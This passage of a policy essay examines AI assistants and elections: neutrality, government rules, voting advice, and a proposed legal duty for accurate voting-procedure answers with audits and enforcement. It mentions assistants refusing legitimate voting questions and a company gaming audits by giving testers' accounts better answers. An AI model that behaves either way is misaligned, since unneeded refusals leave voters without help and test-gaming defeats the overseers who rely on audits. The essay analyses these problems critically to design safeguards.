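Many scholars argue that political neutrality is impossible. As Schaul summarises the argument, a middle position is still a position and tends to benefit the stronger side. Someone also has to decide which questions are open, which views deserve a hearing and which terms to use. "Undocumented immigrant" and "illegal alien" describe the same person, and some readers object to each term. The political middle also varies by country. Public health insurance for everyone is a left-wing proposal in the United States and ordinary policy in much of Europe.

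This argument shows that no answer will seem neutral to everyone, but some answers are still much more slanted than others. For example, a teacher with political opinions can avoid campaigning in class even though she can't be perfectly neutral.

One way to approximate neutrality is to ask users from different parties what they think of the answers. In research described by Stanford Graduate School of Business, Andrew Hall and two coauthors found that users overwhelmingly saw a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. A small change to the instructions made many models more neutral, and users trusted those answers more. According to Schaul, the study surveyed 10,000 Americans, who preferred neutral answers even to ones that matched their own party's views. This method works well for tone and coverage but badly for facts, because a true statement that contradicts a popular belief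 will look biased to the people who hold it.

OpenAI's Sam Altman said in 2023 that users should be able to personalise ChatGPT because "neutral" means different things to different people. Personalisation respects users' choices, but an assistant that adapts to someone's politics may tell her what she already believes.

Kuenzler and Schmid put more hope in competition, since a slant does less damage if users can choose among many assistants. So far, competition has produced less variety than companies advertise. Elon Musk has promoted Grok as "anti-woke", and the social media site Gab markets its model Arya as conservative, but both gave left-leaning answers more often than right-leaning ones in the Post's test.

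Ceren Budak, a professor at the University of Michigan, wants companies to disclose the values they build into their models. Disclosure is the easiest of these proposals to defend because it doesn't require anyone to define neutrality. It would help researchers and journalists more than ordinary voters, because few voters will read a long document before asking an assistant about a ballot measure.

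### When the government is the judge

In July 2025, President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order that sets two conditions for the language models federal agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and to acknowledge uncertainty when the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't distort answers to favour ideological dogmas, and the order gives diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as an example. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgements or can easily see them.

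In December 2025 guidance, the White House budget office told agencies to write both conditions into their contracts and to collect basic documents from vendors, including the rules for acceptable use and a description of the model and its limits. Vendors must also give users a way to report answers that break the conditions.

A government can reasonably specify what it buys, and a civil servant who uses a model to summarise public comments shouldn't get a partisan summary. The order doesn't apply to the assistants that voters use. But Feedbagel's *Anthropic Details Efforts to Make Claude AI Politically Even-Handed* predicts that the changes companies make for the government will reach their public products. That seems likely, because training a separate model for one customer is expensive, although a company could use hidden instructions to keep some differences between the government and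 public versions.

Critics object that a government neutrality test can itself become political pressure. The only dogma the order names, DEI, comes from one side of American politics, and the administration that wrote the order also decides who has complied. A company afraid of losing its contracts might remove accurate statements about racism or transgender people because officials could call those statements partisan. The order's two conditions could also conflict, since a truthful answer about who won the 2020 election might strike some officials as biased against the president. Schaul reports that Democrats fear the order will tilt AI to the right. Republicans would have a similar worry if a later president replaced DEI with a different example.

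There is little sign so far that the pressure has worked. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports on political quizzes given to seven chatbots. Apart from Grok, the chatbots had changed little in response to Washington's shifting politics. In the Post's test, published almost a year after the order, most models still leaned left. But these tests can't detect private agreements between companies and agencies, or topics on which a company quietly makes its model more cautious.

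The guidance is less dangerous than one might expect from the order because it relies mostly on documents, and agencies don't have to grade a model's opinions. A government could reduce the danger further by requiring vendors to publish their own bias tests and to let outsiders repeat them.

### Should an assistant tell people how to vote?

Voting advice is the hardest case, because a user who asks for it wants the assistant to take a side. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Claude declined to recommend anyone when Taylor, the Los Angeles Democrat who wanted to stop Spencer Pratt, first sent it a photo of her ballot. It chose Karen Bass over Nithya Raman only after she asked for links to progressive groups and for strategic options. ChatGPT also resisted at first when Chris Johnson, a libertarian in Georgia, asked which candidate was the most libertarian, but it suggested Brad Raffensperger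 once he told it to rely on voting records.

Claude's advice depended on an assumption that Taylor might not have noticed. Two candidates would advance, so the vote most likely to keep Pratt out was one for whoever was competing with him for second place. If Bass was safely ahead, a vote for Raman would have done more to stop Pratt.

#### The case for answering

Taylor supplied the values and the goal, and Claude only had to work out which vote served them. People ask friends, unions and newspapers for the same help. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, points out that few voters would otherwise spend hours researching the candidates. Rikki Powers, a voter in Baltimore, said he spent about 20 hours researching for his previous election and one hour with Claude for this one. Refusals are also easy to get around, so they mostly affect users who don't know how to rephrase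 a question.

#### The case for declining

An assistant may push many people towards the same candidates, whereas friends give different advice. University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) describes a test in which chatbots recommended parties to fictitious voters. The chatbots recommended three parties far too often, and some never made the Conservatives, the Liberals or the Denmark Democrats their first choice. The voters' views came from real Danish candidates' answers to a questionnaire, so those views are unlikely to explain the uneven results. The Dutch data protection authority found a similar concentration in 2025.

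Even a weak bias could matter in a close race. If a million people vote, 5 percent of them ask an assistant for advice, and its bias moves one in fifty of those to the same candidate, that candidate gains 1,000 votes. These figures are invented, but candidates have won elections by smaller margins.

Campaigns can also try to influence the advice. Strategists have started publishing material in formats that chatbots are more likely to use, such as bullet points. Velez expects current assistants to favour candidates who get more local press and social media coverage. A school board candidate with no press could lose votes simply because the assistant found little about her.

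#### The case for laying out the options

An assistant could instead describe each candidate's positions and leave the choice to the voter. *A conversational AI toolkit for citizen deliberation in party primary elections* (Villaplana and Malý, 2026) presents an open-source tool designed to do this for primaries by organising public information about the candidates. This approach fits the companies' promises of balance, and it works for voters who haven't yet decided what they care about.

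Political even-handedness doesn't remove the assistant's influence, because somebody still chooses which facts to include and whom to list first. It can also frustrate a voter who has explained her values and narrowed the race to two candidates, because she doesn't need another balanced summary of both.

The best response probably depends on what the user has provided. If she has only sent a photograph of her ballot, the assistant has no basis for a recommendation, so it should describe the options and perhaps ask what matters to her. Once she has given her values and a goal, refusing her protects nobody, and the assistant can say which choice fits them as long as it states its assumptions and the best argument for the alternative. If the assistant had done this for Taylor, she would have learned that the advice to choose Bass depended on who was likely to finish third, and she could have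 checked the latest polls before voting.

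## What would a workable civic duty require?

A legal duty for assistants would work best if it covered only questions with official answers, such as those about deadlines, identification rules and polling places. Legislators would still have to choose between requiring correct answers and requiring careful work. Requiring careful work is better, provided that somebody tests the answers to check the quality of the work.

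### Correct answers or careful work

An outcome duty would be simple for the Arizona voter whose licence showed an old address. She could compare the assistant's answer with the state's rule and point to the missing condition, regardless of how the developer had trained or tested its model. But a model can give a complete answer a hundred times and leave something out the next time. A developer could therefore do everything reasonable and still break the law, and could be sure of complying only if its assistant stopped answering.

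A process duty would require the developer to find Arizona's current rule, give the model access to it, test the assistant on realistic questions and fix what went wrong. Some of those questions should come from voters who have recently moved, since the condition matters after a move. The voter would have no claim over a single incomplete answer if the developer had done all this, but a regulator could penalise a developer that had never tested the question.

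A company can complete every step of a process duty without improving its answers. In April 2026 Anthropic reported on whether Claude searched the web when users asked about the midterms. Its two models searched on 92 and 95 percent of more than 600 prompts, and the company concluded that users were "consistently routed to up-to-date information". In June, de la Fuente and colleagues enabled web search and put different questions to Sonnet 4.6, the model that had searched more often. They rated only 64 percent of its English answers accurate and complete.

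A regulator should treat test results as evidence of whether a developer's process was good enough. One bad answer wouldn't break the law, but the developer would have to explain a high failure rate, especially if competitors did much better.

The law would also have to define a failure, and the definition matters a lot, as the gap between Forum AI's 36 and 90 percent figures shows. A better model for a procedural duty is De la Fuente and colleagues' test, under which an answer fails if someone who follows it could be unable to vote. Adding "or have to cast a provisional ballot" would clearly cover the Arizona answer while still letting the assistant leave out most of the statute.

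### What developers promised for the 2026 midterms

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have already promised some of what a duty would require, while Meta and xAI have promised very little.

OpenAI announced on October 20, two weeks before Election Day, that its Democracy Works data was live in ChatGPT across languages. Google changed its position more sharply. In December 2023, it announced that it would restrict election answers in Gemini, and it later extended the restrictions to its AI search summaries. But in September 2026, Richardson (2026) promised official data in those summaries and in the Gemini app in *How we’re supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections*. Anthropic relies mainly on web search and Claude's TurboVote banner.

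Meta shows Facebook and Instagram users official voting information and removes posts that misstate the time, place or method of voting (Meta, 2026). It made no commitment about the answers its assistant, Meta AI, gives. Meta could remove a user's post for giving the wrong election date, yet Meta AI twice gave de la Fuente and colleagues November 4 as Election Day, a day late. Bernard (2026), in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, found no clear election policy at xAI and noted a press report that its assistant readily endorses candidates.

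| Developer | Main promise about voting answers | Accurate and complete in English, June 2026 (de la Fuente and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Democracy Works data and official links in ChatGPT | 89% |
| Google | Official data in AI search summaries and the Gemini app | 84% |
| xAI | No clear policy | 66% |
| Anthropic | TurboVote banner, with web search for recent information | 64% |
| Meta | None for Meta AI | 61% |

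These scores can't show whether OpenAI and Google kept their promises, because the official data arrived after June. The evidence from October is mixed. Gardner's researchers were still finding errors in answers on voting logistics. Wilkins reports that one of the Washington Post's chatbot-written guides, for a voter in Wyoming, listed municipal candidates as running for federal office. That is a bad mistake, but it didn't clearly break the companies' promises, which were mostly about how to vote.

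A written policy was also a poor guide to behaviour. Grok had no such policy but did about as well as Claude on ordinary questions. When the question contained a false claim, Grok and GPT-5.5 referred users to reliable sources more than 90 percent of the time, compared with about 40 percent for Meta AI.

Voluntary promises can be narrow, too. In February 2024, large technology companies pledged "reasonable precautions" against AI-generated images, audio and video that misled voters about how to vote. The pledge didn't cover written answers. Two weeks later, testers reported that nearly two-thirds of Gemini's written answers were wrong, according to PBS's *Chatbot info on U.S. elections is inaccurate, misleading*. Promises can also lapse. Perplexity, an AI search company, opened an election information hub in November 2024, but Bernard found it inactive during the 2026 primaries.

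### What the duty should contain

#### Current official sources

A developer should base procedural answers on current official information and record the source of each rule. This is feasible, since Democracy Works has worked with Google since 2018, according to its *Continuing Our Partnership with Google for the 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026). But the data has gaps. Civic Tech Field Guide's *OpenAI and Democracy Works Partnership* (2026) describes coverage of elections in jurisdictions with more than 5,000 people, so a voter in a village might get no information about her local council elections.

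Auditors could sample answers and check each rule against the page the assistant cited. They shouldn't just count government links, because a company's assistant can cite an official page without using it properly. Government sites supplied 95 percent of GPT-5.5's citations and 38 percent of Gemini's, yet the two models were similarly accurate. States United describes a test commissioned by the New York Times in which 37 to 56 percent of Google's AI summaries, depending on the model, contained claims their sources didn't support.

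Official pages can be wrong or disappear. When the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, tested chatbots, many of the broken links they gave led to government sites, according to Tech Policy Press (2026). The newsletter also raises the harder problem that an administration could spread false election claims through official channels. The law should therefore rank its sources. A binding court ruling would come first, followed by the statute in force, the state election office, and county pages. A federal agency's press release couldn't override any of them on state procedure.

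Even a statute needs checking, because a temporary law can override it, as one did with Arizona's deadline for fixing ballot signatures.

#### A link with every answer

States United wants every answer to include a direct link to the state's election website. The link helps even when the answer is wrong, and anyone can check whether it is there. In early 2026, ChatGPT included such a link in only 31.5 percent of its answers, excluding those to questions about the nearest polling place.

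A company could comply with the law and still hide the official link among many others. ChatGPT already averaged about ten links per answer. The lists that Google showed in place of its summaries included an average of 1.6 links to state government sites, but did not label which link was official. The law should require one clearly labelled link to the official page that answers the question. The Arizona voter would then get a link straight to the official advice about old addresses.

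A banner outside the answer, like Claude's, is more dependable because the model doesn't have to generate it. But people may learn to ignore a banner that always looks the same.

#### Dates and uncertainty

An answer should show which election it covers and when the developer last checked the rule. DeepSeek's model treated 2025 as the current election cycle in 36 of its answers, and a visible date would have given voters a chance to notice. Since a company could put today's date on old information, auditors would need to see when the system retrieved the source.

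Warnings are even easier to fake. A developer could end every answer with "rules may change", which would protect the company without helping the voter. Auditors could instead check whether the assistant's confidence matches its accuracy. Rules it states as certain should nearly always be right, and it should hedge more about a deadline under appeal than about the date of Election Day.

#### Correction after notice

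When someone reports an error, the developer should check the report against the official rule and correct any mistake within a fixed time, perhaps a week normally and one day just before an election. Outside reports can lead developers to improve their assistants. AlgorithmWatch's *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections* describes how the group's research before German state elections in 2024 substantially improved Microsoft Copilot's safeguards against election misinformation.

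A regulator could measure how long corrections take and how often the error returns. Developers could game these measures by fixing only the exact question in the complaint, so testers should reword the question several times and repeat it in other languages. Blocking the whole subject shouldn't count as a correction. Developers would also have to guard against campaigns that report accurate answers as false.

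People who have already received the wrong answer are harder to help. A developer could notify users whose saved conversations covered the rule, but it would have to search those conversations for political questions, and many people would reasonably object.

#### Equal quality across languages

Testers can ask the same questions in two languages and compare how many answers are complete. They should also compare how many answers send users to an official source. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked questions containing false claims, 81 percent of English answers and 69 percent of Spanish ones did so.

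A rule based only on the gap between English and other languages would reward a company for making its English answers worse. The law should therefore set a minimum standard for each language and require refusal rates to be published alongside the scores. It would also need a list of languages. Federal law already requires certain counties to help voters in languages such as Spanish, Chinese and Navajo, and the languages it covers are a sensible place to start.

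#### Tests before elections

Developers should test their assistants before registration closes, before both primaries and general elections, and after any major change to the model. De la Fuente and colleagues warn that partnerships timed for big national elections do little for local and off-year ones.

The tests have to be fairly large. If an assistant answers *n* randomly chosen questions without a failure, we can be 95 percent confident that its true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that fewer than 1 percent of answers fail therefore takes about 300 answers without a failure. Doing this in English and Spanish for all 50 states would take about 30,000 answers per assistant. That is feasible, since Gardner's researchers analysed more than 150,000 answers from seven products.

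Election officials should write the questions for the legal test so that developers can't choose an easy one, and the regulator should keep many of the questions secret until afterwards so that developers can't train their models on them. Anthropic's Claude models scored 99.8 and 100 percent on a separate set of 600 election prompts, but that test measured whether they refused harmful requests and helped with legitimate ones, not whether they gave the right deadline.

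#### Access for outside auditors

Auditors need to test the product voters use. De la Fuente and colleagues had to type every prompt into Meta AI by hand because Meta offered no comparable automated access, and AlgorithmWatch reports that similar barriers greatly restricted its work on chatbots other than Copilot. The law should give approved testers automated access to the consumer version, including its hidden instructions and election features.

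A company might recognise the testers' accounts and give them better answers, much as some carmakers once programmed engines to run cleanly during emissions tests. Auditors could catch this by asking the same questions from ordinary accounts. They could also request anonymised totals, such as how many users followed the official link, without reading anyone's conversations.

### Would refusing be safer?

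Democracy Reporting International's *Inconsistent and Unreliable* describes the group's earlier advice that chatbots should refer users to official sources instead of trying to answer electoral questions. Whether this does less harm than answering depends on how often answers mislead and how much worse off a misled voter is than one who gets no answer.

Let *p* be the share of answers that mislead, *M* the average harm to a misled voter, and *U* the average harm to a voter who gets no answer. Suppose that a share *c* of users follow the official link either way, find the right answer and suffer no harm. The average harm per user is

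answering: (1 − *c*) × *p* × *M*

refusing: (1 − *c*) × *U*

Because *c* is the same in both cases, it cancels out. Refusing does less harm only if

*M* / *U* > 1 / *p*

At the 12 percent rate that de la Fuente and colleagues found in English, refusing to answer is better only if a misled voter is more than about 8.3 times (1 / 0.12) as badly off as a voter who gets no answer. At the 18 percent rate for Spanish, the threshold is about 5.6 times.

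Refusal may also make more people click, because they have nothing else to go on. If *a* is the share who click after an answer and *r* the share who click after a refusal, the condition becomes

*M* / *U* > (1 − *r*) / ((1 − *a*) × *p*)

The last column of the table assumes that 10 percent click after an answer and 40 percent after a refusal. Those two figures are invented, but they show how the result changes.

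| Share of answers that mislead | Factor needed if clicks stay the same | Factor needed if refusal raises clicks from 10% to 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 5.9% (Gardner's October sample) | 17 | 11 |
| 12% (English) | 8.3 | 5.6 |
| 18% (Spanish) | 5.6 | 3.7 |
| 29% (English, counting incomplete answers as misleading) | 3.4 | 2.3 |

The right choice depends on the question. A factor of eight is plausible for a registration deadline, because someone given the wrong date may lose her vote, while someone given no answer knows she still has to look it up. It is much less plausible for a question about what to bring to the polls. The Arizona voter lost some time because her answer was incomplete, but with no answer she might have arrived without any identification.

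The calculation assumes that everyone who reaches the official page understands it, which favours refusal. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher randomly assigned California voters to use either an ordinary digital voter guide or a chatbot with access to official voter guide information. The chatbot made people better at answering in-depth questions about ballot measures. Ballot measures need more explanation than deadlines do, but the experiment suggests that a link to an official document can't fully replace an answer.

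Developers should therefore have their assistants answer voters' questions when they have current official data, and decline with a link when they don't. Better data also weakens the case for refusing. If only 3 percent of answers misled people, refusing would be better only if being misled were more than about 33 times as bad for a voter as getting no answer.

An American law that forced companies to answer questions would face a much harder First Amendment challenge than a law that set standards for the answers they chose to give. A regulator could still publish each assistant's refusal rate, so a company couldn't improve its score by quietly declining the hard questions.

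### Who should carry the duty?

The company that offers the assistant to the public should carry the duty, because it controls the search tool, the hidden instructions and the links on the screen. For ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, that is the developer. The duty should apply even if developers object that they never set out to run a voter information service and that elections are a tiny part of what people ask about. They advertise products that answer almost anything, and the large ones can afford to check their answers.

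The cost of better answers seems modest. In de la Fuente and colleagues' test, answers from GPT-5.5 cost an average of 17.5 cents each, compared with 1.7 cents for DeepSeek's much less accurate model. If five million Americans each asked one question about voting logistics, the difference would be about $800,000. Paying more doesn't guarantee a better answer, but a large developer would struggle to argue that this sum is unreasonable.

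A deployer should carry the duty if it invites civic questions, as a city does when it puts an assistant on its election page. The developer would still have to tell the deployer when the training data ends and where the model performs badly. The burden could fall on small organisations that do this work well. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes VoteMate, a nonprofit assistant that uses Democracy Works' data for the voter's own ballot. A law would fail if it drove VoteMate out of business and left its users with general-purpose chatbots.

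Search engines should carry the duty for the summaries they write. Google could respond by returning to bare lists of links, as it did in February 2026, so the requirement to label the official site should apply to those lists too.

Open-weight models need different treatment because their providers publish the model's internal numbers for anyone to download and can't correct those copies later. Whoever runs such a model as a public service should carry the duty, while the provider should publish the model's training cutoff and its results on civic tests. This leaves nobody responsible to a voter who runs the model on her own computer, which is tolerable because she chose to operate it herself.

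The full duty, including audits, could apply once an assistant's users reach about a tenth of the adult population, which is roughly the EU's proportion and equals about 27 million people in the United States. States United cites Pew figures showing that 44 percent of adults use ChatGPT and about half use some chatbot. In 2026, 8 percent of adults sought election information from chatbots, or about one in six chatbot users. At that rate, an assistant just above the threshold would answer election questions for more than four million people.

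A national threshold would miss a smaller assistant popular in one state or among speakers of one language. Commercial assistants below the threshold should still have to link to the official source and correct errors once notified. These duties cost much less than an audit and would also suit VoteMate.

### Who should enforce it?

A regulator can see patterns that individual voters can't, and can test an assistant before anyone relies on it. The main worry is that a regulator who answers to a president or governor on the ballot might pursue companies whose assistants displeased that politician. Confining the duty to published procedural rules removes much of that opportunity. Legislators could reduce it further by giving both parties seats on the regulator's board, requiring the regulator to release its test questions and scores after each election, and letting companies appeal to a court.

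Private lawsuits don't depend on a regulator's willingness to act, but damages are a problem. Courts can't easily put a price on a wasted trip, so a statute would probably set a fixed sum. At $500 each, the roughly 300,000 people who may have received a misleading chatbot answer in 2026 could claim $150 million. That liability might lead a developer to stop answering, and would probably make a court more suspicious of the law under the First Amendment. A narrower right would let a voter or election official ask a judge to order a correction if the developer ignored a complaint.

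A safe harbour would protect developers that passed an independent audit from penalties for individual errors. This would give them a reason to cooperate and make answering civic questions less risky. But a company that pays its own auditor, as the DSA requires, may get a lenient one, and an annual audit can be out of date within months. A safe harbour also has little value in the United States, because developers there currently face hardly any liability for civic errors. It would work only alongside a duty that a regulator could enforce.

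The best combination is a regulator that runs the tests, a safe harbour for developers that pass their audits, and court orders for errors they leave uncorrected. The safe harbour should not cover an error the developer knew about and failed to fix in time.

The Arizona voter would receive no money under this arrangement. She could report the missing condition, and the developer would have a week to add it, or a day if the election was near. If the developer did nothing, a county official could take the complaint to court, and the developer would lose its protection for that error.
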